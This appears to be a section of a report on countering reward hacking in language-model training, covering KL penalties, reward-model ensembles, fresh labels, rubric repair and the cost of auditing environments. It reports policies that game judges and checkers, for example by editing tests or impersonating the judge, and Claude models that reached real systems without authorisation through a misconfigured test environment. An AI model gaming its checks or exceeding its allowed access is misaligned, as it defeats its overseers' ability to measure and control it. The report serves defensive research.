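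Developers can also reward good conduct directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model whose reinforcement learning included a small share of conversations that tested traits such as honesty and humility. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including some that test for cheating. This training adds little computation, but someone has to write realistic scenarios and decide how to grade them.

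### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty and early stopping both keep the policy in the region where the reward is more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two were equivalent in their effect on the gold score, which depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. At the same KL, a penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score, so its reward was a less reliable measure of its quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

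The penalty needs a reference model, which accounts for a tenth of the operations in single-pass PPO with equal-sized networks. Early stopping alone avoids this computation, but the developer can only tell when to stop from the oracle's judgments. If people compare each of ten saved policies with the SFT model 400 times, each win rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. At $0.70 each, the 4,000 comparisons cost $2,800, much less than a large training run.

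Neither method corrects the reward. Both also treat all changes to the model alike, although a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour while the KL stays low.

### Ensembles and fresh labels

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Suppose three reward models give a good answer 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and give nonsense 3.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The first model alone scores the nonsense higher. Averaging the three scores puts the good answer narrowly ahead, 1.0 to 0.9, and taking the lowest score for each puts it further ahead, 0.9 to −0.5.

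An ensemble of reward models works only if the models make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share biases, such as a preference for length, and Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a possible weakness of their experiment. An ensemble therefore protects better against chance errors than against flaws in the data. Taking the lowest score also reduces the reward for good but unusual answers. Using five reward models instead of one would raise the operations for single-pass PPO from 20N to 28N per token, or by 40%, and add 64 GB of memory if each model has 8 billion parameters.

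Fresh labels correct errors in the region the policy has reached. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a developer trains a new reward model after each of k equal stretches of training, each stretch covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). Adding the stretches gives:

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, a single reward model gives a gain of 1.79. Two rounds would give 3.03 and four would give 4.28. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount but doubles the labelling cost if every round needs as many labels as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. New labels also repeat any mistake that labellers make consistently, such as rewarding copied sentences.

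### Repairing rubrics

A more careful rubric can close a known loophole. For example, the rubric from He and colleagues closed one in which answers merely claimed to comply. But someone has to notice the exploit first, and the policy may find another as training continues. Hu and colleagues cite cases in which policies learned to impersonate the judge or to cheat in ways too subtle for it to catch.

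Longer rubrics also take more compute to apply. If a judge checks 20 criteria separately for each of 16 rollouts, every prompt needs 320 calls to the judge. Checking all the criteria in one call takes less compute, but the judge may check each one less thoroughly.

### Building and auditing environments

For an agent that writes software or operates a computer, the reward is one part of a training environment. Someone also has to write the task, supply files and tools, isolate the program from other systems, and confirm that the task can be solved without cheating. The checker must accept every reasonable solution and reject shortcuts such as editing the tests.

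Small errors in this work can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet. ITmedia adds that the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and that in one case a fictional target had the same name as a real website. These were evaluation environments, but training environments need the same care.

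ITmedia also reports figures on maintenance, which are rarely published. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of cheating while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April, the company stopped changes to its production environments for about a month to review them and their rewards. More than 10% of the environments in use had problems, including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and wrong settings.

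Anthropic has not published the cost of this work, so these figures are rough estimates. At the $100 per task that Zhu and Kang assumed, 10,000 tasks would cost $1 million to create. If 10% were faulty, 1,000 would need to be repaired or discarded. If an engineer needs half an hour to read each task and try to cheat its checker, auditing all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Auditing a random sample of 300 would take 150 hours and estimate the fault rate to within about 2 percentage points, but it would find only about 30 of the faulty tasks.

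Skipping the audit can cost more than doing it. A developer that has to discard three days of training on 10,000 chips, at $2 per chip-hour, loses $1.44 million of computation. The audit also has to be repeated, because tasks become too easy and need replacing, software updates can break a checker, and a stronger policy may find a loophole that earlier ones missed.
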